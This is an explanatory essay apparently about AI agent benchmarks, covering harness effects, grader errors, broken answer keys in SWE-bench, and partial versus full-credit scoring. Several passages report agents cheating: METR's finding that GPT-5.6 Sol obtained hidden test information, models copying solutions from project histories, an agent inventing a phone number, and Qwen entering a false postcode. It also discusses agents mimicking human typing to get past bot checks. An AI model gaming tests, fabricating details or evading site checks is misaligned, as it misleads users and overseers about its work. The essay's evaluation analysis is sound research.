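The choice of harness matters even to someone who has already chosen a leading model. Astra passed 65.3% of runs in Pi and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.9-point difference is more than twice the overall gap between Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon. Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in Pi but lost to it by 7.6 points in Claude Code. The average cost of an Astra run ranged from $0.60 in Pi to $1.94 in OpenClaw.

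It isn't clear what causes these differences, because changing the harness changes the instructions, tools and surrounding software at once. OpenAI's models made far more tool calls in Claude Code than elsewhere, but more calls don't necessarily mean worse results. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 9.2 points below its average in Claude Code, and part of the reason may be that about 19% of its runs there seem to have left no files.

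On average, the choice of harness made little difference to safety. Runs broke a safety condition most often with Claude Code (17.5%) and least often with Codex (14.5%). Among runs that left files, the rate was between 14.3% and 14.7% for all five harnesses.

The harness can matter much more on other kinds of task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports on a test in which agents have to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal for themselves. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests. The median ShellBench run took between one and three minutes, depending on the harness, so its agents had less to remember. An errand that lasts for days, such as dealing with a cancelled return flight, may depend on the harness's memory far more than the small differences between harnesses on ShellBench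 suggest.

### Who built and graded the test

GPT-6.1 Sol was tested on ShellBench, but it also helped select the scenarios and screen the tasks, and it graded 90 of the 100 tasks. It finished third, so it didn't obviously favour its own answers. But Astra, also from OpenAI, finished first by 0.6 points, and even slight leniency towards answers in a familiar style could explain that lead. Regrading a sample of runs with another company's model would be an easy check.

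To test the judge, Koc and colleagues had people grade a sample of individual conditions without seeing its verdicts. Their grades matched the judge's on 250 of 278 conditions (89.9%). They matched 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. Because one failed condition fails the whole run, wrongly failed conditions could lower the pass rates considerably, while wrongly passed ones raise them. Nobody graded complete runs by hand, so the net effect is unknown.

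The judge also grades inconsistently. When the researchers had it grade the same 40 submissions repeatedly, it gave six of them both a pass and a fail. Some of Astra's mixed results over three attempts may therefore come from the grading rather than from Astra.

The paper also has a conflict of interest. The lead author works for the foundation behind OpenClaw, one of the five harnesses, and several other authors maintain its software. OpenClaw came first, though by only a hundredth of a percentage point over Pi. The paper reports results unfavourable to OpenClaw, which had the highest average cost and fell from first to fourth when the researchers removed the source and outdated-information conditions. Bias in the harness comparison therefore seems unlikely to have mattered much, especially as the practical conclusion is that the harnesses differ little on average.

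Many of the other authors work for Parsewave, the company whose review process produced the tasks. The company has used the same process to make training tasks for leading AI labs. If some of the tested models trained on similar tasks, they may have an advantage on this test that wouldn't carry over to a real laptop, though the paper gives no evidence either way.

The way tasks were screened makes the scores harder to interpret. Before accepting a task, reviewers saw how GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 performed on it. If they rejected tasks that were easy for these two models, both would score lower than they would on ordinary requests, and so would other models with similar strengths. The paper doesn't give the pass rate at which a task counted as too easy or too hard. A stricter or looser threshold could have raised or lowered Astra's 62.5% score considerably.

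Koc and colleagues report no human baseline. Reviewers judged the tasks fair, but that doesn't show how a competent assistant would score under the same rules when given 188 files and a 43-word request. On the OSWorld desktop tasks, people scored only about 72%. If careful people would pass 95% of ShellBench, Astra is far behind them, but if they would also often forget to name the fifth source, much of the remaining gap is due to the rubric.

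### OpenAI's own test of everyday tasks

On 2 November 2026, three weeks before ShellBench appeared, OpenAI announced LifeVal, a benchmark of everyday tasks. HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*, which draws on CNN's reporting, reports that Astra scored 80% overall. GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, scored 49.3%.

OpenAI began with surveys of how people spend their time and then asked about 4,000 people what they would like an AI assistant to help with. About 100 ChatGPT users wrote the tasks and rubrics and described the personal information they would give the model. They had to show that they understood what a good answer looked like. For example, someone proposing a financial planning task needed several years' experience of working with a financial adviser.

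This is a sensible way to find out what users care about. ShellBench's developers had to guess which mistakes would matter to an imaginary user, whereas the people who wrote LifeVal's rubrics could judge by their own needs. LifeVal can also include errands that people want help with but don't yet trust an assistant to do, which would be rare in a record of past requests.

Astra scores 17.5 points higher on LifeVal than on ShellBench, and differences in scoring could explain much of the gap. An agent that meets 95% of its rubric conditions would score 95% with partial credit, but might pass only about two thirds of its runs under ShellBench's rule. On one LifeVal task, finding a kindergarten after a move, the score was 93.1%, which could come from partial credit or from averaging many attempts. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI has not released the scoring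 code, the full set of tasks or the margins of error, so outsiders can't tell which.

The benchmarks also differ in content. ShellBench plants old records, near-identical names and private details, and more than half of its rubric conditions concern safety. LifeVal tests whether a model can navigate websites, use its chat history and reach conclusions that suit the user. A model could be very good at finding a kindergarten that fits a family's budget and commute and still rely on an outdated timetable in a folder of saved pages.

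OpenAI also had much more opportunity to prepare for its own test. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI ने लॉन्च किया LifeVal* (2026) quotes the company's announcement, which says OpenAI spent the past year using LifeVal to "measure and improve" its models. That is a good use of a benchmark, but it makes the rise from 49.3% to 80% a less reliable guide to progress on other errands. Part of the gain presumably reflects general improvement, and part may come from fixing weaknesses that LifeVal exposed.

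OpenAI publicised examples on which Astra scored above its overall 80%. ETV Bharat lists five: 93.1% for the kindergarten task, 98% for organising volunteers before a flood, 100% for finding a home within a family's budget, 96.3% for arranging to watch a match with a grandmother who lives far away, and 90.4% for a meal plan for a parent with diabetes. These average about 96%, so Astra must have done much worse on other tasks. Results for those tasks would be more useful to anyone deciding what to delegate.

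### When the world changes during the task

In ShellBench, the email about Marlowe Bistro's private party is already in the inbox when the agent starts. In real use, the email might arrive after the agent has recommended the restaurant and is writing to the guests. An agent that reads every file once and then acts would catch the email in ShellBench but miss one that arrived later.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, tests this second situation. It has 1,120 scenarios on a simulated phone, where messages can arrive and circumstances can change while the agent is thinking. Some actions must happen at a particular time or in response to a particular event, so a slow agent can fail a task that it would have completed correctly given more time.

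This makes reasoning effort a trade-off. On ShellBench, 11 of the 12 models did better at their highest reasoning effort than at their lowest, but nothing in the workspace changed while they thought. When an agent is using a phone to book a table that may go to someone else, thinking longer may make it book too late. *Gaia2* reports this kind of trade-off between reasoning and efficiency. It also plots how many scenarios an agent solves within a given budget, which separates successes that need a large budget from those that need a small one.

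Some scenarios involve other agents too. *ARE* (2025), the paper on the software that runs Gaia2, explains that an app such as shopping or email can be replaced with an agent that specialises in it. The user's agent then has to tell the other agent what it needs and keep it informed, instead of using the app directly. A travel assistant might face something similar if an airline replaced its search page with a booking agent. Some of the user's instructions could then be lost when one language model passes them to the other. ShellBench doesn't test for this kind of failure.

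Gaia2's grader checks the actions an agent takes to change something, such as sending a message or adding an appointment. ShellBench grades most tasks on the files left at the end. Checking actions can reveal damage that isn't visible in the final state. For example, if an agent sends three guests the wrong address for a restaurant and then the right one, everyone may still get there, but the record of actions will include the three wrong messages.

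The changes in Gaia2 are still planned by its designers and happen on a simulated phone with simulated apps. Gaia2 acknowledges that a gap remains between simulation and reality. Real websites also involve redesigns, login checks and payments that a test can't simply reset.

### Living in one person's computer

ShellBench gives the agent a new workspace for each task and lets it use files, commands and software connections. *MyPCBench* (2026) instead sets 184 tasks on one computer, which belongs to the fictional office manager Michael Scott. Agents operate its Linux desktop and Firefox browser as a person would.

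Having a single owner makes it possible to test whether an agent can use the details of that person's life across many errands. The agent may need records from several applications to work out which "Katherine" the user means or which card they normally pay with. It can also make mistakes in operating the screen. In ShellBench an agent can read a spreadsheet directly, but on a desktop it may have to find the right window and notice that half the table is out of view.

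The drawback of this depth is that all the results concern one invented man with one set of software. An agent that does well might cope badly with someone who speaks a different language, lives in a different country or uses a different kind of computer. A famous character like Michael Scott is also an odd choice for testing personal knowledge, because language models have probably read a good deal about him in training and may guess facts they should have looked up.

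*MyPCBench* uses a public fictional character partly to keep sensitive information out of the test. The paper says that the test doesn't cover behaviour that appears only with genuinely sensitive data, and it warns against treating a good score as permission to give agents access to real accounts. An agent with access to a family's email will find medical letters, bank statements and private arguments, and none of the test's 184 tasks can show how it would handle them.

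## Live websites and real purchases

Many researchers build copies of websites to test shopping agents. Real purchases would be the most direct test, but running one grocery order fifty times would result in fifty deliveries. WebArena, for example, has 812 tasks on copied sites that run on the researchers' own computers.

Researchers can reset a copied site after every run, as they can with a seeded workspace, and nobody is charged for the orders an agent places. But copies leave out much of what makes real sites difficult. Products don't sell out, prices stay the same, and nobody redesigns the checkout page. The agent seldom has to close a pop-up, fetch a login code from an email account or get past software that checks whether the visitor is human.

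A live site has all these obstacles, but researchers can't repeat a test on it exactly. If an agent books a table on Monday but fails on Thursday, the agent may have changed its plan, or the restaurant may have filled up. This is a serious problem for pass^k, which only makes sense if the task is the same in all k runs. Researchers also have to stop the agent just before it places an order, so they can't see what it would do next.

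### From 15 websites to 136

WebVoyager, where Operator scored 87%, covers 15 live sites. In *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), Xue and colleagues tested agents on Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live sites, and the agents did much worse than earlier scores had suggested. One likely reason is that developers can tune an agent to the quirks of 15 sites much more easily than to those of 136.

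That result is for agents from early 2025, and the benchmark is now a poor guide to newer ones. Princeton's team has paused adding new models to its *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard while it works on measuring reliability.

The tasks are also fairly harmless. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies them as read-only, meaning the agent looks things up without changing anything.

### How ClawBench stops an order

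ClawBench consists of tasks that end with the agent submitting something, such as an order, a booking, a review or a job application. Participants listed websites they regularly use and suggested realistic tasks. The researchers removed tasks that they couldn't test safely or that required a paid subscription, a code sent to a phone or a government ID. This left 153 tasks on 144 live sites. A person then completed each task in a recorded browser, typically in about four and a half minutes.

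When someone presses "Place order" on a shopping site, the browser sends a message to the shop's computers. For each task, the researchers identified the message that would make the action final. Their software saves the contents of that message and blocks it, but lets all other traffic through. The agent therefore uses the real site until the last click, and the shop never receives the order.

The agent acts for an invented person called Alex Green, who has a home address in Toronto, a résumé, a working email account and a fake credit card. It has 30 minutes to finish the task, and its instructions are to do so without asking for confirmation or more information.

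For each run, the researchers record video, screenshots, web traffic, the agent's messages, and its clicks and keystrokes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compares these records with the person's run and decides whether the agent passed. The agent may take a different route from the person, as long as it reaches an equivalent result.

Eight models attempted every task once, using the OpenClaw harness. These are the results for five of them:

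| Model | Tasks passed | Average cost per task | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | $7.51 | 10 minutes |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | $1.02 | 10 minutes |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | $0.64 | 29 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | $3.34 | 16 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | $1.91 | 3 minutes |

The eight models all failed the same 68 of the 153 tasks, and no task was passed by all eight. Qwen 3.5 tied for the best travel score by passing 4 of the 13 travel tasks. GPT-5.4's score is a poor measure of how well it uses websites, because at least half of its runs ended without a web request.

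Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 66.4% on WebArena-Verified, a revised version of WebArena, according to Neurohive's *ClawBench*. That is about twice its score on ClawBench. Live websites may explain some of the difference, but the tasks also differ, and ClawBench's often involve long forms. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give agents the same errands on a live site and on a copy of it.

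### What went wrong on the live sites

Zhang and colleagues read the records of 26 of Sonnet's failed runs. Some runs had more than one problem.

| Problem | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A bot check stopped the agent | 8 | The reference manager Zotero's site rejected the automated browser |
| The agent stopped before submitting | 7 | It left a car listing on AutoTrader half finished |
| It got stuck at login or sign-up | 5 | It entered an email address on Instacart and went no further |
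| It chose the wrong product | 4 | It picked the wrong pack of chicken nuggets on DoorDash |
| It repeated actions without progress | 3 | It took 1,204 actions on Airbnb before time ran out |
| It invented information | 2 | It gave a charity a made-up phone number |

Websites can easily detect agents, which leave 3 to 16 milliseconds between keystrokes and don't move a mouse across the page. The people in the study left about 200 milliseconds. When GLM-5 tried to apply for a flat on the property site Zillow, it reached a button that visitors must hold down to prove they are human. It recognised the button as a test but failed to get past it, then went to a different property site, where it submitted nothing.

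But bot checks explain only part of the low scores. If the sample is typical, they stopped Sonnet on about 31 of its 102 failed tasks. Excluding those tasks would raise its success rate from 33% to about 42%. These estimates are rough because the sample has only 26 runs.

The researchers describe many of the other failures as hesitation at the last step, but the test may have caused some of them. On the cosmetics site Soko Glam, Sonnet put the right two products in the basket and was typing the delivery address when the record ended, less than three minutes into the run. The checkout page had just sent a message that resembled the final order, although most of the address was still missing. ClawBench can end a run when it detects such a message, so it may have stopped Sonnet partway through typing a word.

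The chicken nuggets are also a doubtful example. The request was for one box of 20, and Sonnet put one in the basket. The judge expected two boxes of ten, apparently because that was what the person had bought. (Sonnet would have failed anyway, because it didn't complete the checkout.)

Some passes are doubtful too. One task was to get car insurance quotes from Insurify, which serves only the United States. The site rejected Alex Green's Toronto postcode, so Qwen 3.5 entered one from New York and got the quotes. The judge passed the run, though the quotes would be useless to a driver in Toronto. The run that gave the charity a made-up phone number also passed.

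### After the last click

ClawBench can't show whether an agent gets what it tried to buy. In the half-term flight booking, the test ends before the agent has to deal with the bank's code or the cancelled return flight. It would also miss a declined card, or a confirmation with a different date from the one the agent entered. Researchers could test all of this on a copied site, where they could let the order go through, if they built those steps into the copy.

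At least 104 of the eight models' 215 passing runs, nearly half, never reached the final submission. The software caught a final submission in only 111 of all 1,224 runs, and some of those runs failed. The rules allow a pass without a final submission in some cases, such as when an agent does everything correctly until a site demands a verifiable phone number. It's fair not to count that against the agent, but its user still wouldn't have a booking.

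The second version of ClawBench, with 130 tasks on 63 platforms, is stricter. An agent passes a task only if the software catches a final message of the right kind and a language model then confirms that its contents match the request. On TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* leaderboard in May 2026, a model called Owl Alpha reached the right kind of final message in 63 tasks, but the contents were right in only 24, or 18.5% of all 130 tasks. If the software hadn't blocked them, many of the other 39 messages could have become wrong orders, bookings or applications.

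The 18.5% isn't comparable with Sonnet's 33.3% on the first version because the rule is different. At the end of May, NAIL Group, which runs the project, still gave 33.3% as the top score. All these results predate Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so they are weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026.

A few companies have let agents complete real purchases. In July 2026, the payments company Visa (2026) announced that agents had bought products from merchants' live websites in several European countries. Rzeczpospolita's *AI zrobi zakupy za Polaków?* reports that in a similar trial in Poland, the buyer had to authorise every transaction. Like the Travelport flight, these purchases are good evidence that the payment systems can work with agents. But the merchants had agreed to take part, so their sites were presumably less likely than an ordinary shop's to block the agents.

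### A shopper who doesn't say everything

ClawBench tells agents not to ask questions, so it can't test whether they would find out what a user has left unsaid. Visa tested this in a shopping benchmark published on 5 November 2026. It ran 22 models from 12 labs through 15 scenarios, such as helping a customer choose a television, a laptop or a personal care appliance.

In *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026), another agent played the customer. It had a list of needs but volunteered only some of them. In one scenario, the customer mentioned a brand that a relative had recommended and a membership with a supplier. The model had to ask about the budget, the video format of the family's recordings and what the television had to do for gaming.

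To pass, a model must uncover every need on the list and then make the right decision. If no product fits, the right decision is to buy nothing.

Visa gave each model three attempts at each of 15 scenarios, or 45 runs. Overall, the models passed 57.2% of runs. The best two, from Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse families, each passed 82.2% (37 of 45), and the worst passed 28.9% (13 of 45). Roberts's figure of 15 shopping trips per agent leaves out the repeat attempts.

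Models passed all three attempts at a scenario only 34.2% of the time. If you watched one successful run chosen at random, there would be about a 60% chance that the same model had passed that scenario all three times. (UDN's *Visa 首創「AI 智慧購物評測」 測試通過率平均僅有五成*, a Taiwanese news report, gives slightly lower figures, 56.6% for single runs and 33% for all three, presumably from another version of the results.)

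In 54% of the failed runs, or about 23% of all runs, the model still made a purchase. Some of these purchases may have suited the customer, because Visa also fails a model that picks a good television without asking enough questions, which is a sensible way to exclude lucky guesses.

Asking good questions seems to matter a lot. The five models that uncovered the most customer needs passed 70.2% of runs, compared with 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. But part of this gap follows from the scoring, since a model that misses a need can't pass. As in Thinkingbox, the simulated customer may also be easier to deal with than a real one, who might not know which video format the family's recordings use.

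The test covers choosing a product. Visa says it will add checkout, payment and order placement later.

Visa has a commercial interest in the results. It sells services for purchases made by agents, and two weeks after publishing the benchmark, it expanded a programme that helps merchants prepare for such purchases. The website that hosts the benchmark has also invited businesses to request an "Agent Score" for their own sites, according to the directory entry in Ora's *Visa Payments Frontier*. Poor results help sell these services, but good results might encourage shoppers to trust agents with their cards, so any bias could run either way. Visa has published replays of the attempts, so outsiders can check some of the verdicts.

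### Mistakes, unstated wishes and blocked agents

The ClawBench and Visa scores each combine failures that need different fixes. When Sonnet enters an email address on Instacart and then stops, the agent caused the failure. A more capable model may do better, and its developers can train it on similar errands. Checking the basket against the request at the end would also catch some wrong products.

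A more capable model can't infer that a family's videos are in HDR10+ if nobody has said so. The agent has to ask, look through the user's records or let the user fill in a list of preferences beforehand. But a shopper who has to answer twenty questions might as well choose the television without an agent. Tests should therefore count questions as well as successes. An instruction to proceed without asking, like the one in ClawBench, makes sense when the request is complete but is risky when it isn't.

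When a site blocks agents, a better model or a clearer request doesn't give the agent permission to enter. Bot checks also keep out fraudsters, but Visa acknowledges that they can block legitimate purchases by mistake. In October 2025, Visa introduced a protocol, developed with the internet company Cloudflare, that helps retailers tell approved shopping agents from malicious bots, according to Axios' *Visa preps for AI holiday shoppers, agentic commerce* (2025).

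Estimates of how often agents get stuck on ordinary shopping sites are still poor. PYMNTS's *Visa Says Payment Choice Keeps High-Value Shoppers at Checkout* quotes an estimate that about 70% of agents fail somewhere before completing a purchase on sites designed for people. The figure comes from an interview about Visa's work, so it deserves less weight than ClawBench's recorded runs. It also includes agents that misread a page, a problem that permission to enter the site wouldn't fix.

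ClawBench's rules make it hard to tell whether an agent failed because it couldn't do the task or because the site blocked it. An agent that meets a bot check must try to solve it, and fails if it can't. An agent that stopped and handed the browser to its user would also fail, although the user might get past the check in a few seconds. A developer could also raise an agent's score by making it type and move the mouse like a person, which would get it past checks that site owners installed to keep bots out.

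Visa's protocol can help only where the merchant wants agents as customers. United doesn't, so an agent that got past its checks would be breaking the airline's rules, and the traveller might have to deal with the consequences.

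## Whether the grader can be trusted

ClawBench's grader passed an agent that got New York car insurance quotes for a driver in Toronto. Every success rate depends on verdicts like this one, so a grader that is too lenient or too strict makes an agent look better or worse than it is.

A grading program quickly applies the same rule to every run, but it checks only what its author thought of. If it looks for a calendar entry called "Dentist", it will fail an agent that wrote "Dental appointment". A person would accept either title, but people are slow and don't always agree with each other. A language model can also handle unexpected wording and can read thousands of results, but it makes mistakes too, and may make the same ones as the agent it is grading.

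### How often graders get it wrong

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, checked 150 runs that programs had recorded as failures on five benchmarks. The verdict was wrong in 23 runs (15.3%). In 16 of those, the agent had done what the task asked, and in the other seven the task was impossible. On WebArena, an agent correctly listed five book recommendations but was marked as failing. One OSWorld task required the battery percentage of a virtual computer that had no battery.

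Dong and colleagues audited runs that grading programs had marked as failures. The programs were wrong about 5 of 23 runs on WebArena and 10 of 57 on OSWorld. They found no mistakes in 24 runs on WorkArena, where the grader checks particular fields in business records. If a program failed an agent on 40% of its runs and 11% of those runs were actually successes, the agent's true success rate would be about 64% rather than 60%. The audit didn't cover runs marked as successes, so it didn't measure how often the programs passed bad work.

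Human graders are inconsistent too. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed human-written code that the projects had already accepted. Without knowing where each piece came from, they approved only 68%. They rated the average piece about 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably matters of taste.

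Language models disagree at least as readily. Dong and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet the same instructions and the same records of 150 agent runs. The models disagreed on 74 runs, either about whether the agent had really failed or about why. Explaining a failure is harder than spotting one, so they presumably disagreed less about whether the agent had failed. Two groups of people who couldn't see the models' answers reviewed all 74 runs.

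A language model is easier to trust with a narrow question than with an overall mark. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab, describes a successor to OSWorld with 108 much longer computer tasks. The researchers graded with programs wherever they could and left 11.5% of the total score to a language model, which answers yes-or-no questions. They kept a question only if the model could consistently tell correct results from similar wrong ones. This is a sensible precaution, but a model that passes the test can still misjudge a result that nobody foresaw.

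It also helps if the judge and the agent are different models. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) tested a harness on the same benchmark using one Qwen model as the agent, the simulated user and the judge. If that model misreads a receipt while filling in a form, it may well misread it again when checking the form.

Grading errors matter more as agents improve. Suppose a grader gives the wrong verdict 1% of the time, at random. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time would still score 59.8%. An agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time would score 98.9%, and about nine in ten of its recorded failures would be grading errors. Even a perfect agent would appear to pass all 20 runs of a task only 82% of the time. To confirm very high reliability, researchers therefore have to check the recorded failures by hand or use a far more accurate grader.

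### Wrong answer keys

A grader can apply its rule perfectly and still misjudge an agent if the answer key is wrong. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer service benchmark that introduced pass^k. The Princeton tracker's *Benchmark* page for the original tasks lists wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. Its *Benchmark* page for the corrected set adds that some tasks involved dates that had already passed, which made the requested action impossible.

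Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were clearly more accurate on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set of 50, and also better calibrated. An agent that handles a request correctly and reports 95% confidence looks overconfident if the answer key marks it wrong.

Consistency didn't reliably improve. This makes sense because a wrong answer key, like a broken tool, usually makes an agent fail consistently, so repeating a task can't reveal a bad key. Checking whether any other agent passes can help. Kimi K3 passed, at least once, most of the Thinkingbox tasks that GPT-6 Astra never passed, so impossible tasks are unlikely to explain most of Astra's failures there.

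Coding benchmarks have had more thorough audits. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The agent gets a description of a problem and the unfixed code, then writes a fix. A program checks the fix by running tests that the agent can't see. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and keeping the ones that seemed sound.

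In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that many faults remained in the benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of the 82, the tests required a detail that the description didn't mention. For example, one set of tests worked only if the agent had created a function called "get_annotation", a name it had no way of knowing. In another 26, the tests checked for work that the description didn't ask for. One description mentioned a single bug, but the tests checked the fixes for three.

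The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems that o3 found hard. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of all 500, but OpenAI didn't audit the other 362, so the true share may be higher. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), which corrects a benchmark of questions about long documents, has the same limitation. Its corrections came from questions that one system answered confidently but were marked wrong, and it notes that only a random audit would give the overall error rate. Auditing only failures also tends to raise scores, because it finds correct answers that the grader rejected but misses wrong answers that the grader accepted.

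OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, based on its writer's audit of the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. This is compatible with OpenAI's figures, because a broken task isn't always unsolvable. The engineers in OpenAI's audit named weak tests, which let unfinished work pass, as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks.

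Even so, the best reported score on those tasks was 80.3%, or about 587 of the 731. The human reviewers had found only 482 that weren't broken, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. It could have passed them because the tests were weak, because it guessed what they checked for, or because it had seen the answers.

### Passing without doing the task

Agents can see the answers in training, since both benchmarks come from public code. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a detail that the description didn't mention, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included that detail, which appears in the project's later release notes. Agents can also find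 answers during a run. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

An agent may also exploit a flaw in the test. METR (2026) counts this, and any strategy the task forbids, as cheating. It found cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. In some runs, the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer instead of solving the problem.

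The estimate of the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, depended almost entirely on how METR treated those runs.

| Runs with cheating count as | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks, passes three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if we discard those runs, and 70% if it counts as success. The difference is even larger for the time horizon, because a higher success rate on the longest tasks pushes the estimate beyond the lengths that METR's tasks cover well.

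METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is the right choice for anyone who wants the work done. It may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. But it could also overstate it, because any cheating that METR missed still counts as success. Discarding the runs sounds neutral, but it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It relied partly on other benchmark results from OpenAI to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. (OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.)

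METR believes that the rate of cheating depends on the harness's instructions and the exact wording of the task, as well as on the model.

Everyday tasks can have similar loopholes. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of an agent that has to find the shortest walking route. The grader checks only the places along the way, so a driving route through the same places would pass. Even if the agent made an honest mistake, its score would be too high. To find such gaps, the team read through runs and had coding agents write tests designed to fool the grader.

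### Partial credit and finished tasks

OSWorld 2.0 also shows how one set of runs can produce two very different scores. Its tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours and have about 27 checkpoints each. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must find the right amount among messy receipts, recover an employee's details from an old report, and react to an email that arrives partway through.

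Claude Opus 4.8 did best in the benchmark's first results, from June 2026, fully completing 20.6% of the tasks and scoring 54.8% with partial credit. In September, OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. This is almost certainly a partial-credit score, since the company's GPT-5.5 had fully completed only 13.0% of the tasks a few months earlier but scored 49.5% with partial credit. The like-for-like comparison is therefore with Opus 4.8's 54.8%. Comparing Astra's score with Opus 4.8's 20.6% would make it seem that agents had become more than three times as good over the summer.

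Suppose an expense claim has five equally important parts: the amount, the receipts, the account code, the correction in the late email, and the final submission. An agent files five claims.

| Claim | Parts done correctly | Partial credit | Finished? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 5 | 100% | Yes |
| 2 | 4 of 5 | 80% | No |
| 3 | 4 of 5 | 80% | No |
| 4 | 3 of 5 | 60% | No |
| 5 | 2 of 5 | 40% | No |
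| **Overall** | **18 of 25** | **72%** | **20%** |

Both percentages are correct. In practice, the employee has one claim that is ready and four that need more work.

We can't work out how many tasks Astra finished from its partial score of 72.6%. It could have finished 72.6% of them and made no progress on the rest, or got most of the way through every task and finished none. Past results don't give us a reliable way to convert one figure into the other either. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same partial score (49.5% and 48.9%), but Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 only 13.0%. In August, *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reported that a newer model had completed 21.2% with a partial score of 53.3%, which is slightly more completed tasks than Opus 4.8 but slightly less partial credit.

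Partial credit is useful to researchers because it separates an agent that nearly finishes from one that does nothing. It can also suit a user whose task divides neatly, since a list of eight suitable flats is still useful if the user asked for ten. For a flight booking, it overstates what an agent has achieved, because a booking with the right dates and the wrong passenger is useless. The parts that agents missed on OSWorld 2.0 were often ones users would care about, such as stated conditions and information that arrived late. None of the compared models finished a task that takes a person more than 163 minutes, although they still earned a good deal of partial credit on those tasks.

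All-or-nothing scoring can be too harsh. In ShellBench's dinner task, most agents chose the right restaurant but failed because they didn't name every source. Researchers should publish both all-or-nothing and partial-credit scores, and label each.

### Work that passes the tests but needs redoing

A result can pass every automatic check and still be unusable. METR has tested this by having people review code that had passed automatic tests. In 2025, its own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. A 2026 study is stronger because the reviewers were four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. They reviewed 296 code changes that five AI models had written for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

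The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, after METR adjusted for their strictness. METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, the approval rate for human code, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%. On average, the models' adjusted scores were about 24 points lower than their test scores, compared with 35 points lower without the adjustment.

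Some changes were rejected only because they were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others didn't fix the original problem or broke other parts of the program, and the tests should ideally have caught these failures.

METR does not claim that this is the best the models could do. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the code after a review. Clearer instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different for the agents of late 2026. But the result shows that code often passed the tests without being ready to use, even when the changes were small (the original human fixes averaged about 17 lines).

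METR also checked for the opposite error and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a good solution in only 1 of 27 cases. This result and OpenAI's finding of 82 faulty problems in the same benchmark could both be right, even though they seem to conflict, because the samples differ and a change can be bad even when the test that rejects it is unfair. SWE-bench Verified may understate agents' ability on some problems because its tests are too strict and overstate it on others because its tests miss bad work.

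The same gap can arise in everyday tasks, though they have no maintainers. A program can confirm that an agent sent the right teacher a message with the right date, but it can't easily check whether the message was so curt that the parent would have to apologise for it.

### Checking the grader

Different faults need different checks, partly because they move the score in different directions.

| Fault | Effect on the score | What helps |
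|---|---|---|
| The key is wrong or the tests are too strict | Too low | Audit the keys, and solve the tasks by hand |
| The tests miss unfinished or harmful work | Too high | Have people grade whole results |
| The agent exploits the test | Too high | Read the records of successful runs |
| The agent has seen the answers | Too high | Write new tasks and keep them private |

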